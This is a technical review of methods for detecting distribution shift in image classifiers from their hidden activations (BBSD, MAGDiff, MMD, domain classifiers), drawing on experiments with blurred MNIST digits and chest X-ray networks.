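The best layer-by-layer figures for blur come from Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used ResNet18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10 pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. For each layer, they condensed an image's activations aᵢ into one number, the energy:

E = −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)

They then measured how well this number separates clean images from corrupted ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted image scores further in the chosen direction than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

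| Corruption | Energy of the logits | Energy of the best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| Motion blur | 75.8% | 93.5% |
| Frosted glass blur | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 99.7% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 83.0% |

The best hidden layer beat the logits for all 19 corruptions. But Guglielmo and Masana chose that layer, and whether high or low energy should count as suspicious, after seeing which images were corrupted, which an operator facing an unknown shift can't do. Their scores are for single images, so they don't directly give the power of a test on a batch. Blur also lowers accuracy sharply on CIFAR-10, so the blur results are weak evidence about shifts that barely change it.

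Early layers, which respond to edges and simple textures, detected corruptions well, while later layers tended to be better at detecting images of unfamiliar classes. Because no layer was best for everything, Guglielmo and Masana tried combining the energies of all layers, but on images of unfamiliar classes none of their three methods consistently beat the logits alone.

Other comparisons also found no single layer that is always best. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations of layers were similar when the training dataset stayed the same but differed widely between datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers of a medical model that links images to text gave the strongest results on microscope images of tissue. The paper attributes this to the importance of fine texture. Arnal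 and colleagues also got somewhat more power from an earlier dense layer than from the last one on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, reached the apparently opposite conclusion that a shift affects intermediate layers less than the penultimate layer. They studied face photographs in which some groups, such as blond men, are rare. For each group, they divided the average squared distance between training and test representations by the average squared distance among the training representations. A ratio of one means that the test images are no further from the training images than those are from each other. For rare groups, the ratio was furthest from one at the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh consider the stability of intermediate layers an advantage, because a new classifier built on one often copes better with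 shifted data. On one face dataset, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy was 82 percent with such a classifier, compared with 56 percent when only the last layer was retrained.

Their result and that of Guglielmo and Masana can both be true, because a low ratio doesn't mean that a shift is hard to detect. If 1,000 independent activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and a shift moves one of them by 3, the ratio rises by only 9/2,000, or 0.0045, yet a test on that activation would need very few images. The training and test images also came from the same group, so part of the gap at the penultimate layer may reflect how closely the network had fitted its few training examples.

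### Changes that a representation absorbs

A hidden representation can also fail to register a change that is obvious to a person. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined the penultimate layers of two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the activations of 100 reference images and scaled the average to sum to one, which gave a typical profile Q. They scaled each new image's activations in the same way to get a profile P, and measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here a sum over activations k:

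D(P‖Q) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ/Qₖ)

Turkish road scenes consistently diverged more from a reference set of Indian road scenes than other Indian scenes did. Standing and sleeping cats had nearly identical divergences from a reference set of sleeping cats. Ponde and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet does little to make a network separate poses, whereas the roads differ in vegetation, vehicles, markings and surroundings, which probably affect features the network already uses.

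This small study compares images with one average profile and doesn't estimate a test's power. The scaling removes any change that multiplies all activations by the same factor, and another measure might separate the poses. The road photographs may also differ in camera or image processing, because they came from unmatched public collections. Still, the cats show that images can change without an activation monitor detecting it.

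### An exact test on chest X-rays

In most experiments, a shift changes the representation and the outputs together, so it is hard to know which change caused an alarm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated the two by editing the representations directly. They used two public DenseNet-121 chest X-ray classifiers, each trained on a different dataset. Each network passes a representation of 1,024 activations through a linear layer with 18 outputs. Badea and colleagues analysed five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Because an X-ray can show several findings at once, the networks convert each logit to a probability separately instead of applying a softmax across them.

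One monitor reduced the representation to 64 principal components, the directions in which the reference images vary most. The other used the five logits. Both compared 200 reference X-rays with 200 new ones, using an approximation of maximum mean discrepancy. To find the p-value, Badea and colleagues shuffled the 400 X-rays between the two groups 999 times and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as the original.

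The null-space intervention took the direction of greatest variation among the reference representations, removed the part that affects any of the 18 outputs, and added the rest to every representation. Testing three strengths on each of the two networks gave six cases. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the logit monitor in none. The alarms were correct because the representations had changed, even though the answers had not.

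The interventions were fairly strong but not extreme. Their test statistics ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of those produced by ordinary changes to the images. The 30 image conditions covered ten kinds of change, including blur, noise, rotation and altered brightness, at three strengths each. Badea and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two other architectures, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, and trained new linear output layers for them.

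| Change | Networks | Representation alarms | Logit alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space intervention | DenseNets | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Null-space intervention | other two | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Image conditions | DenseNets | 58 of 60 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Image conditions | other two | 57 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Offset added to all five logits | DenseNets | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Offset added to all five logits | other two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

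Each DenseNet monitor raised only one or two alarms in 30 trials without a shift, so false alarms don't explain the difference on the image conditions. At the weakest shift strength, the representation monitor still detected 90 percent of conditions, compared with 45 percent for the logit monitor.

Badea and colleagues also measured how much of the movement caused by the image conditions lay in the null space of the five logits, where the last layer cancels it. For the median condition, this was 86 to 87 percent of the movement's squared length, compared with 99.5 percent for a random direction. The share that did affect the logits was therefore about 26 to 28 times as large for real image changes as for random movements.

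As a reverse control, Badea and colleagues raised all five logits by the same amount, using the smallest change to the representation that would do so. The table lists these offsets. In the DenseNets, the representation monitor still raised more alarms than the logit monitor. In the other two networks, the logit monitor detected all four of the larger offsets and the representation monitor detected none. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, since the full representation still contained everything needed to compute the logits. The representation monitor probably missed the change because it was small compared with the representation's ordinary variation, or because the reduction to 64 components removed it.

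Because of that reduction, the representation monitor cannot detect changes outside the 64 components it keeps. When Badea and colleagues moved the DenseNet representations in a direction outside those components that also left the five logits unchanged, the monitor raised no alarm in six cases, with p-values between 0.56 and 0.87. In a separate run, keeping 256 components instead of 16 raised the share of image conditions detected from 92 to 98 percent.

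### From an alarm to a loss of performance

Badea and colleagues then asked whether the size of a monitor's signal predicts how much performance suffers. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A prediction of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the Brier score when the finding is present and 0.64 when it is absent, so lower scores are better. Unlike accuracy, the score responds to any change in the probabilities. Harm here means the rise in the score when the same X-rays are altered.

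For each signal, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple rule to predict harm on nine kinds of image change in one DenseNet, then tested it on the tenth kind in the other DenseNet. The baseline ignored the signal and always predicted the average harm across those nine kinds. In the table, 1 means that a signal's prediction error equals the baseline's, and lower values are better. "Mean" signals measure how far the average moved, and "MMD" signals use the approximate maximum mean discrepancy.

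| Signal | Brier harm, DenseNets | AUC loss, DenseNets | Brier harm, other two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, mean | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Representation, MMD | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Logits, mean | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probabilities, mean | 0.46 | 1.63 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

In the DenseNets, neither representation signal predicted Brier harm better than the baseline. Three output signals (the mean shift in the logits and both probability signals) did so after correction for multiple tests. The probability signals have a built-in advantage because the Brier score is computed from the same probabilities.

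For AUC, which here measures how often the network ranks an X-ray with a finding above one without it, the representation MMD signal had the lowest error, slightly below the MMD signals from the logits and probabilities. The mean shift in the probabilities, which had been best for Brier harm, did much worse than the baseline. This makes sense because raising every logit for a finding by the same amount changes the probabilities and usually the Brier score, but not the order of the X-rays, and therefore not the AUC.

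The evidence that representation signals fail to predict Brier harm is weaker than the evidence for the null-space result. In the other two networks, the representation signals cut the baseline's error by over 40 percent, although the probability signals still did better. Both DenseNets were also weak classifiers on these X-rays, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714. Badea and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.75 in advance, but they kept both networks and narrowed their claims. Better networks might give different rankings. The other two networks passed 0.75, but Badea and colleagues added them after the main analysis and tested them on the same X-rays and artificial image changes, so neither comparison tests a natural shift between hospitals.

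The null-space result follows from the algebra of the last layer, so it holds however good the classifier is, as long as that layer stays fixed. If an operator retrains the layer, adds an output or uses the representation for another purpose, a previously harmless movement may begin to affect the answers.

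## How a detector turns activations into an alarm

Rabanser and colleagues split the design of a detector into a few choices: how to represent each image, which two-sample test to run, and how to combine the results if there are several tests. Most detectors follow the same steps:

1. Collect a reference sample of images from conditions in which the classifier works well.
2. Collect a sample of new images, which need no labels.
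3. Run both samples through the trained network and record a representation of each image.
4. Compute a statistic that measures how much the two sets of representations differ.
5. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold that chance alone would rarely reach.

The reference sample should contain only images that the network did not train on. A network fits its training images more closely than other images, so a test could detect that difference even when the distribution has not shifted. Rabanser and colleagues used training images only to fit the dimensionality reduction, then compared validation images with test images.

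The two samples should also be collected in the same way. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The reference rows and the new rows were sampled differently, and this alone made some columns that resembled ID numbers differ between the samples. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm every time, with or without a real shift. One such column is enough to cause this, because the corrected test's decision depends only on the smallest p-value.

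The threshold must depend on the sample size. A standard formula sets it for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but the population stability index, a popular measure in credit scoring, is often used with a fixed threshold of 0.2. To compute the index, values are sorted into bins and (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share) is summed over the bins. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution did not change. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on fewer than one day with 250. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average index of about 9/50 = 0.18 for 50 records and 0.04 for 250.

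### Black box shift detection

BBSD uses the classifier's outputs as the representation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced it with the example of a classifier that reads chest X-rays. For months the classifier predicts pneumonia for 0.1 percent of patients, then one week in January it predicts pneumonia for 5 percent. The classifier is the same, so the X-rays it receives must have changed.

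Their guarantee concerns label shift. Write p for the old distribution, q for the new one, y for the true class and ŷ for the predicted class. If the images within each class look the same as before, the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates, so

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

Suppose the classifier predicts pneumonia for 90 percent of patients who have it and 20 percent of those who don't. If 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, the share of positive predictions is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27 percent. If 30 percent have it, the share is 41 percent. Each rate of pneumonia gives a different share of positive predictions, so a change in the share means the rate has changed, even though this classifier is not very accurate. The method would fail if the classifier predicted pneumonia for half of each group, because the share would then be 50 percent whatever the true rate.

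With more classes, the corresponding condition is an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often each predicted class occurs with each true class. Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data. Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class proportions change. A test on a finite sample can still miss a small change, and a better classifier gives the test more power.

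The proof doesn't apply to covariate shift, because the classifier's mistake rates can change. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of 4s and 9s, and blur makes the network classify 5 percent of the 4s as 9s and 5 percent of the 9s as 4s. Accuracy falls, but the number of predictions for each class stays the same, so a test on predicted classes can't detect the blur.

The version of BBSD that Rabanser and colleagues recommend applies the ten corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the whole confidence vector. In the example of the 4s and 9s, it could detect a drop in confidence even though the counts of predicted classes hadn't changed. It also detected more shifts overall than a chi-squared test on predicted classes, but this result is empirical, and the method still has no guarantee for covariate shift. No version of BBSD can detect a shift that moves representations only along the null space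 of the last layer.

### MAGDiff

MAGDiff uses the individual products that a layer computes before summing them. In a dense layer, output neuron j receives the sum of the products W(j,i)x(i) over all input neurons i. Arnal and colleagues represent the layer as a graph with an edge from every input neuron i to every output neuron j, weighted by W(j,i)x(i). This graph is called the activation graph G(x) of the image.

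Their worked example has two inputs and three outputs. The rows of W are (−1, 0), (2, 4) and (3, −2), and the input vector is (1, −2).

| | Edge from input 1 | Edge from input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0 × (−2) = 0 | −1 |
| Output 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × (−2) = −8 | −6 |
| Output 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | (−2) × (−2) = 4 | 7 |

An ordinary layer passes on only the sums, after adding b and applying φ. MAGDiff uses the six edge weights.

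For each class c, Arnal and colleagues average the graphs of 1,000 random training images of that class, edge by edge, to get a mean graph Ḡ_c. For a new image they compute the Frobenius distance to each mean graph, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all edges:

MAGDiff(x)_c = ‖G(x) − Ḡ_c‖

With ten classes, each image gets ten distances, which the detector tests the same way BBSD tests the ten confidences. The detector needs no extra training.

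The definition also has a simpler form, which Arnal and colleagues don't give but which takes only a few lines to derive. W is the same for every image, so the mean graph of a class is the graph of that class's mean activations, m_c. The difference on the edge from i to j is therefore W(j,i)(x(i) − m_c(i)). Squaring and adding over all edges gives

MAGDiff(x)_c² = Σᵢ ‖W(·,i)‖² (x(i) − m_c(i))²

where ‖W(·,i)‖² is the sum of the squared weights on the edges leaving neuron i. MAGDiff is thus an ordinary Euclidean distance between activations, except that it first multiplies each activation by the norm of its neuron's outgoing weights.

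For the layer in the worked example, the squared norms are 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 for input 1 and 0 + 16 + 4 = 20 for input 2. If a class has mean activations (2, −1), both activations of the example image differ from the mean by 1, so the squared distance is 14 + 20 = 34 and the distance is about 5.8. Comparing the two graphs edge by edge also gives a squared distance of 1 + 0 + 4 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 34.

The formula shows that MAGDiff on the last layer measures the activations entering that layer, so it can respond to changes that the layer then cancels. For example, a layer with one output and W = (1, −1) gives Wx = 0 for both (1, 1) and (2, 2), but the edge weights for these inputs are (1, −1) and (2, −2), so their graphs are √2 apart. The formula also lets an operator store one list of mean activations per class instead of a matrix.

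The weighting can also make a detector miss a shift. Even a large change in a neuron's activation doesn't affect the distance if the neuron has no outgoing weight. A neuron with large outgoing weights and a lot of ordinary variation can dominate the distance and hide a small, consistent change in other neurons.

MAGDiff also loses information by reducing each representation to ten distances. These determine where the (weighted) representation lies along the directions that separate the class means, and how far it extends in other directions, but not which ones. Suppose there are three activations with outgoing norms of 1, and two classes with means (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The points (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are both √2 from each mean. If a shift moved every image from one point to the other, MAGDiff would raise no alarm, but a test on the second activation would detect the shift with a small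 sample.

Arnal and colleagues plot the distances to one class for clean MNIST digits. The plot has a peak near zero, presumably from digits of that class, and random noise makes the peak much smaller. About a tenth of the digits belong to each class, so losing the whole peak would open a gap of only about 0.1 between the cumulative curves. With 100 images in each sample, the corrected test raises an alarm only when the gap reaches about 0.24, so a reliable alarm at that sample size must also depend on changes in the distances of other digits.

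Arnal and colleagues expected MAGDiff to help with covariate shift but not with label shift, because the confidence vector already summarises what the network has extracted about the class. In their experiments, MAGDiff did no better than BBSD under label shift.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

BBSD and MAGDiff test each number separately, so they can miss a change in how the numbers vary together. Suppose two activations are both 0 for half of the old data and both 1 for the other half. In the new data, only the first is 1 half the time, and only the second is 1 the other half. Each activation still has the same distribution, so separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests can't detect the shift.

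Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole representations. It uses a kernel κ, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The usual choice is

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. For m old representations x and n new ones x′, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(m² − m) Σ_{i≠j} κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n² − n) Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ_{i,j} κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

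The estimate is the average similarity among old images, plus the average among new images, minus twice the average between old and new images. If there is no shift, it is close to zero and may be slightly negative.

A permutation test gives the p-value, using the same shuffling that Badea and colleagues used on the chest X-rays. Suppose the old values are 0 and 1, the new values are 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The average similarity is 0.37 within each group and 0.10 between groups, so MMD² is about 0.53. Of the six ways to divide four values into two labelled pairs, only the original and the same split with its labels swapped give a result this large, so p = 2/6. Four images are far too few for an alarm, but the procedure is the same for larger samples.

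The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the statistic uses every pair of images. Two samples of 1,000 contain about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million. Rabanser and colleagues therefore stopped at 1,000 new images for these tests. An approximation that needs less computation turns each representation into D random wave-shaped features and compares the average features of the two samples. Pullu and colleagues give the following computational requirements for n images with d activations each.

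| Test | Cost of one statistic grows with |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each activation | n d log n |
| MMD with all pairs | n² d |
| MMD with D random features | n D d |

For 10,000 images and D = 500, the approximation needs about a twentieth of the work. For small batches, the hardware can matter more. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports that, for batches of 16 images, MMD on a graphics processor took less time than Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on an ordinary processor.

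MMD also depends heavily on how the representation is scaled. When Singh shifted only the age column of the census records by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the shift on up to 90 percent of days. One likely reason is that some of the 14 columns have values in the tens of thousands or more, and the preprocessing Singh describes doesn't rescale them. A difference of 20 years would then barely affect the distance between two records. The same problem can occur with activations if a few neurons have much larger values than the rest.

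### Training a classifier to separate old from new

A domain classifier learns the difference between the samples instead of using a fixed measure of it. The operator labels every old image 0 and every new image 1, then splits both samples in half. The operator trains a model on one half of each sample and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. If there is no shift, the predictions are no better than chance, so the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of one half.

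With 100 old and 100 new images, 100 remain for the test, and the model must get at least 61 right for a two-sided test to be significant at α = 0.05. With 1,000 of each, 532 correct answers out of 1,000 are enough. Small samples weaken the method because the model has few examples to learn from and the test has few answers to count. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the method did badly with 100 or fewer new images but improved with more.

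Their domain classifier worked on pixels, but the same method works on activations. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on driving scenarios, trains the classifier on latent representations and measures the shift by how far its accuracy exceeds one half. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, so the excess is at most TV/2, apart from sampling error. It can be much less if the classifier is too simple to learn the difference.

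The new sample may contain many normal images alongside the shifted ones. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats normal driving photographs as known examples and learns to recognise shifted ones without full labels for bad conditions. Its detector uses activations from the sixth block of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and separated normal photographs from those taken in bad conditions with an AUC of 83 percent.

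A domain classifier can also help explain an alarm, because an operator can look at the images with the most extreme scores. When Rabanser and colleagues compared MNIST's standard training and test sets, they detected a shift, and many of the most distinctive images were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly further to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. Pixel-by-pixel Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests confirmed the difference. The smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a corrected threshold of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. So even a reference sample from a standard dataset may differ from the data it should match, although the researchers classed this shift as harmless using their check for harm.

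### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, Almansour and Tonguz applied existing tests to the penultimate layer of networks trained on one collection of aerial photographs. Accuracy was about 5 to 14 points lower on images from two other collections. Detection generally improved as batches grew from 16 to 64 images, but in one comparison the Cramér-von Mises test already did well with 16. This test adds up squared gaps between the two cumulative curves, so many moderate gaps can count for as much as one large one. The main comparison gives alarm rates only for shifted batches, so it is hard to tell whether the test is more sensitive or just raises more alarms on shifted and unshifted batches alike.

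*CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, measures how well the usual directions of variation describe a new image. It averages the activations from two stages of a convolutional network over the image area and finds the 64 principal components of 1,500 training images. With μ as the average training representation and V as the matrix of components, it computes

R²(x) = 1 − ‖(x − μ) − VᵀV(x − μ)‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

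An R² near 1 means that almost all of the image's difference from the average lies within the 64 components. A low R² means that much of it lies outside them, in the part that Badea and colleagues' monitor discarded. R² can instead miss shifts within the components. If a shift pushes images further out along one of them, R² rises and the images look more typical. *CAMEO* therefore also reports the average shift per activation, in standard deviations. This average responds to movement in any direction, but if one activation in 500 moves by two standard deviations, it changes by at most 0.004.

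Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the same products of weights and activations as MAGDiff, but label each product as significant or not. A product is significant if its absolute value exceeds n times the sum of its row, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant, and then measure how far apart the classes are.

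In the example MAGDiff layer, the row sums are −1, −6 and 7 and n is 2, so the cut-offs are −2, −12 and 14. Every product in the first two rows is significant, including the zero, and none in the third row is. As written, the rule treats every connection in a row with a negative sum as significant, however weak it is.

For one ImageNet network, the average separation between classes fell from 0.365 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on stylised pictures. The two sets don't cover the same number of classes, so the change of style may not explain the whole drop. Khaitan and Banerjee offer the method as a way to diagnose the network rather than to replace a detector. The method has no alarm threshold, and it needs labels to sort new images by true class.

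Yeh and Yang (2025) provide a test in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They use a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each image, they draw several sets of weights and build activation graphs with edge weights |W(j,i)x(i)|. In each layer they keep only the maximum spanning tree, the set of edges with the largest total weight that connects all neurons without forming a loop. They measure how much the sorted edge weights vary between draws and average this over the layers to get one number per image. They then compare the numbers from two batches using a permutation test on the Wasserstein distance.

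A network trained on MNIST gave p-values of 0.001 for three other datasets and 0.946 for MNIST itself. For a network trained on house numbers, the paper's text lists CIFAR-10 as undetected at the 0.05 level, but its table gives p = 0.026, which is below that level. Replacing digits with clothes or animals is a far larger change than a slight blur. An operator can add MAGDiff to an ordinary classifier, but this method needs a Bayesian network.

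Two other methods are meant to identify what has changed. *LatentDiff* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a longer list of mostly zero values, many of them tied to a recognisable concept. It compares the distribution of each value between two sets of images to find concepts that are more common in one set. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracks parts of CLIP, a model that links images to text, across photographs of cars from different years. Its signals correlated at 0.85 with the true share of yellow cars and at 0.71 with the share of convertibles. Such methods suit changes in what images show, but slight blur may not correspond to any single concept.

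*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations to predict which individual answers are wrong, rather than to detect that a batch has changed.

### Testing every day

False alarms add up over repeated tests just as they do over several features. An operator who runs an independent test at α = 0.05 every day for 30 days should expect 1.5 false alarms, with a 79 percent chance of at least one. Singh counted fewer than one false alarm for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in the simulation without a shift. But the counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, even though Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, so they are weak evidence about corrected thresholds.

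An operator can divide α by the number of planned tests only if that number is known, and a monitor often has no planned end. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses a test designed for continuous checking. Tests of this family typically work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit and can never go into debt. If there is no shift, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, so raising an alarm at 20 units keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole run at or below 5 percent, however often the operator looks.

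In the paper's image experiment, the detector scores each CIFAR-10 image by the entropy of the network's confidence vector, which is higher when the network spreads its confidence over several classes. The detector gets at most 50 clean images for calibration, then a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones. Because the score comes from the confidence vector, the detector has the same limitation as BBSD.

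## Experiments with blurred MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images

Arnal and colleagues provide the best evidence that a test can detect blur that barely affects accuracy. They ran two detectors, MAGDiff and BBSD, on the same altered images. Both apply the same tests, so they differ only in the ten numbers they compute for each image.

### Design of the experiment

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Arnal and colleagues used the small convolutional networks that score 98.6 and 91.1 percent on clean images. They altered the 10,000 test images of each dataset with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, Gaussian blur, or a geometric change that randomly combines rotation, translation, zoom and shear. They applied each alteration at six intensities, numbered I to VI, to 25, 50 or 100 percent of the images.

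The experiments use blur intensities chosen so that both detectors would almost always miss the weakest shifts and easily catch the strongest. The power figures therefore don't indicate how often a detector would succeed in practice, and are more useful for comparing the two detectors at the same setting.

They estimated power with the simulation described earlier, using samples of 10 to 1,000 images on each side and a 5 percent significance level. The 1,500 repetitions per setting keep the sampling error of each estimate within about 2.5 percentage points.

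The altered set was made from the same 10,000 pictures as the clean set, so only the alteration could make the two sets differ. An operator's old and new images would be different pictures. Arnal and colleagues expect this to matter little, because two samples of about 100 have almost no pictures in common. (With 1,000 on each side, about 90 pictures would appear in both samples.)

If only a share δ of the images is blurred, the shift is harder to detect. Let F₀ be the cumulative curve of one MAGDiff distance for sharp images and F_b the curve for blurred ones. The mixed set has the curve F₁ = (1 − δ)F₀ + δF_b, so

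F₀ − F₁ = δ(F₀ − F_b)

Blurring half the images instead of all of them halves the gap that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is used to detect. It also halves the loss of accuracy, since the classifier's accuracy on the sharp images doesn't change.

### Results for blurred digits

The table gives the percentage of trials in which each detector raised an alarm when half the MNIST digits were blurred. MAGDiff used the last dense layer.

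| Images per sample | MAGDiff, II | BBSD, II | MAGDiff, IV | BBSD, IV | MAGDiff, VI | BBSD, VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 63.1 | 0.3 | 92.4 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 1.5 | 100 | 22.1 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 11.3 | 100 | 88.5 |
| 1,000 | 40.7 | 0.1 | 100 | 44.9 | 100 | 100 |

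With 100 images, MAGDiff detected the strongest blur in 92 percent of trials and BBSD in 5 percent. But BBSD detected the same blur in every trial with 1,000 images, so the blur does change the confidence vectors. Relative to the ordinary variation between digits, that change is much smaller than the one MAGDiff measures.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the gap is for BBSD than for MAGDiff. A test's power is around one half when the true gap between the curves is close to the gap the test requires. At intensity IV, MAGDiff came near that power with 100 images, where the corrected test requires a gap of about 0.24. BBSD came near it with 1,000 images, where the required gap is about 0.08. Only half the digits were blurred, so the gaps between fully sharp and fully blurred sets would be about twice as large, roughly 0.5 for MAGDiff and 0.15 for BBSD. Someone guessing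 whether a single digit was sharp or blurred would therefore be right about 75 percent of the time using the most informative MAGDiff distance, and about 58 percent using the most informative confidence.

With 100 images, MAGDiff detected the intensity II blur 4.3 percent of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate the test allows. With 1,000 images, it still missed the blur more than half the time.

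### Blur compared with noise and geometric changes

An intensity of IV for blur has no particular relation to an intensity of IV for noise, so comparing shifts at the same number would be misleading. It is more informative to pick intensities at which MAGDiff does about equally well and then look at BBSD. With 100 images per sample, half of them altered, the results on MNIST were:

| Alteration | Intensity | MAGDiff | BBSD |
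|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric change | V | 90.6% | 37.0% |
| Gaussian noise | IV | 93.3% | 17.6% |
| Gaussian blur | VI | 92.4% | 5.3% |

BBSD did worst on blur, probably because blur moves the activations entering the last layer mostly in directions that have little effect on the class scores. Badea and colleagues measured this pattern in chest X-ray networks, but Arnal and colleagues did not measure it for digits.

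The detectors also differed greatly on weak noise. At intensity II with 1,000 images, MAGDiff detected the noise in 99.9 percent of trials and BBSD in 6.1 percent. At intensity VI, both detected it in almost every trial with 100 images.

(Two of the paper's tables disagree slightly about BBSD. For the geometric change at intensity IV with 100 images, one gives a power of 11.5 percent and the other 15.5, which is more than the sampling error would normally allow. The difference is small compared with MAGDiff's 78.5 percent.)

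### Fashion-MNIST and the choice of layer

On Fashion-MNIST, MAGDiff had no advantage when it used the last layer. Arnal and colleagues report the average power over all shift types, intensities, shares of altered images and sample sizes:

| Features | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence vector (BBSD) | 25.1% | 46.2% |
| MAGDiff, last dense layer | 51.9% | 44.9% |
| MAGDiff, second to last | 53.0% | 47.6% |
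| MAGDiff, third to last | 56.4% | 53.7% |

On the last layer, the method scored 1.3 points below BBSD. This gap is small but larger than the sampling error, which Arnal and colleagues put at 0.1 points or less. They say it was the only case in which BBSD did better. On the third-to-last layer, the method scored 7.5 points above BBSD. The layers ranked in the same order on both datasets, which makes it less likely that the third-to-last layer did best by chance. Still, two datasets and one small architecture are weak evidence for which layer to choose in another network.

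The averages also can't be compared across the two columns, because Arnal and colleagues set the intensities separately for each dataset. BBSD's higher average on Fashion-MNIST may just reflect stronger shifts.

None of these averages is specific to blur. The paper shows power curves but no table for Fashion-MNIST under blur alone, so almost all the numerical evidence for detecting harmless blur comes from MNIST.

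On MNIST, Arnal and colleagues also varied how MAGDiff measures the distance between activation graphs. Replacing the Frobenius norm with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, gave almost identical results. A norm based on the largest row sum of absolute values did worse but still beat BBSD in almost all cases. More complicated versions, including one that summarised the topology of each graph, did not improve the results in early trials.

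### How much accuracy changed

The claim that accuracy hardly changed is based on a remark in the appendix, where Arnal and colleagues write that for Gaussian blur on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, "the model accuracy is only minimally impacted", while their method can still reliably detect the shift. They give the accuracies only as plotted curves and the blur widths only in the accompanying code.

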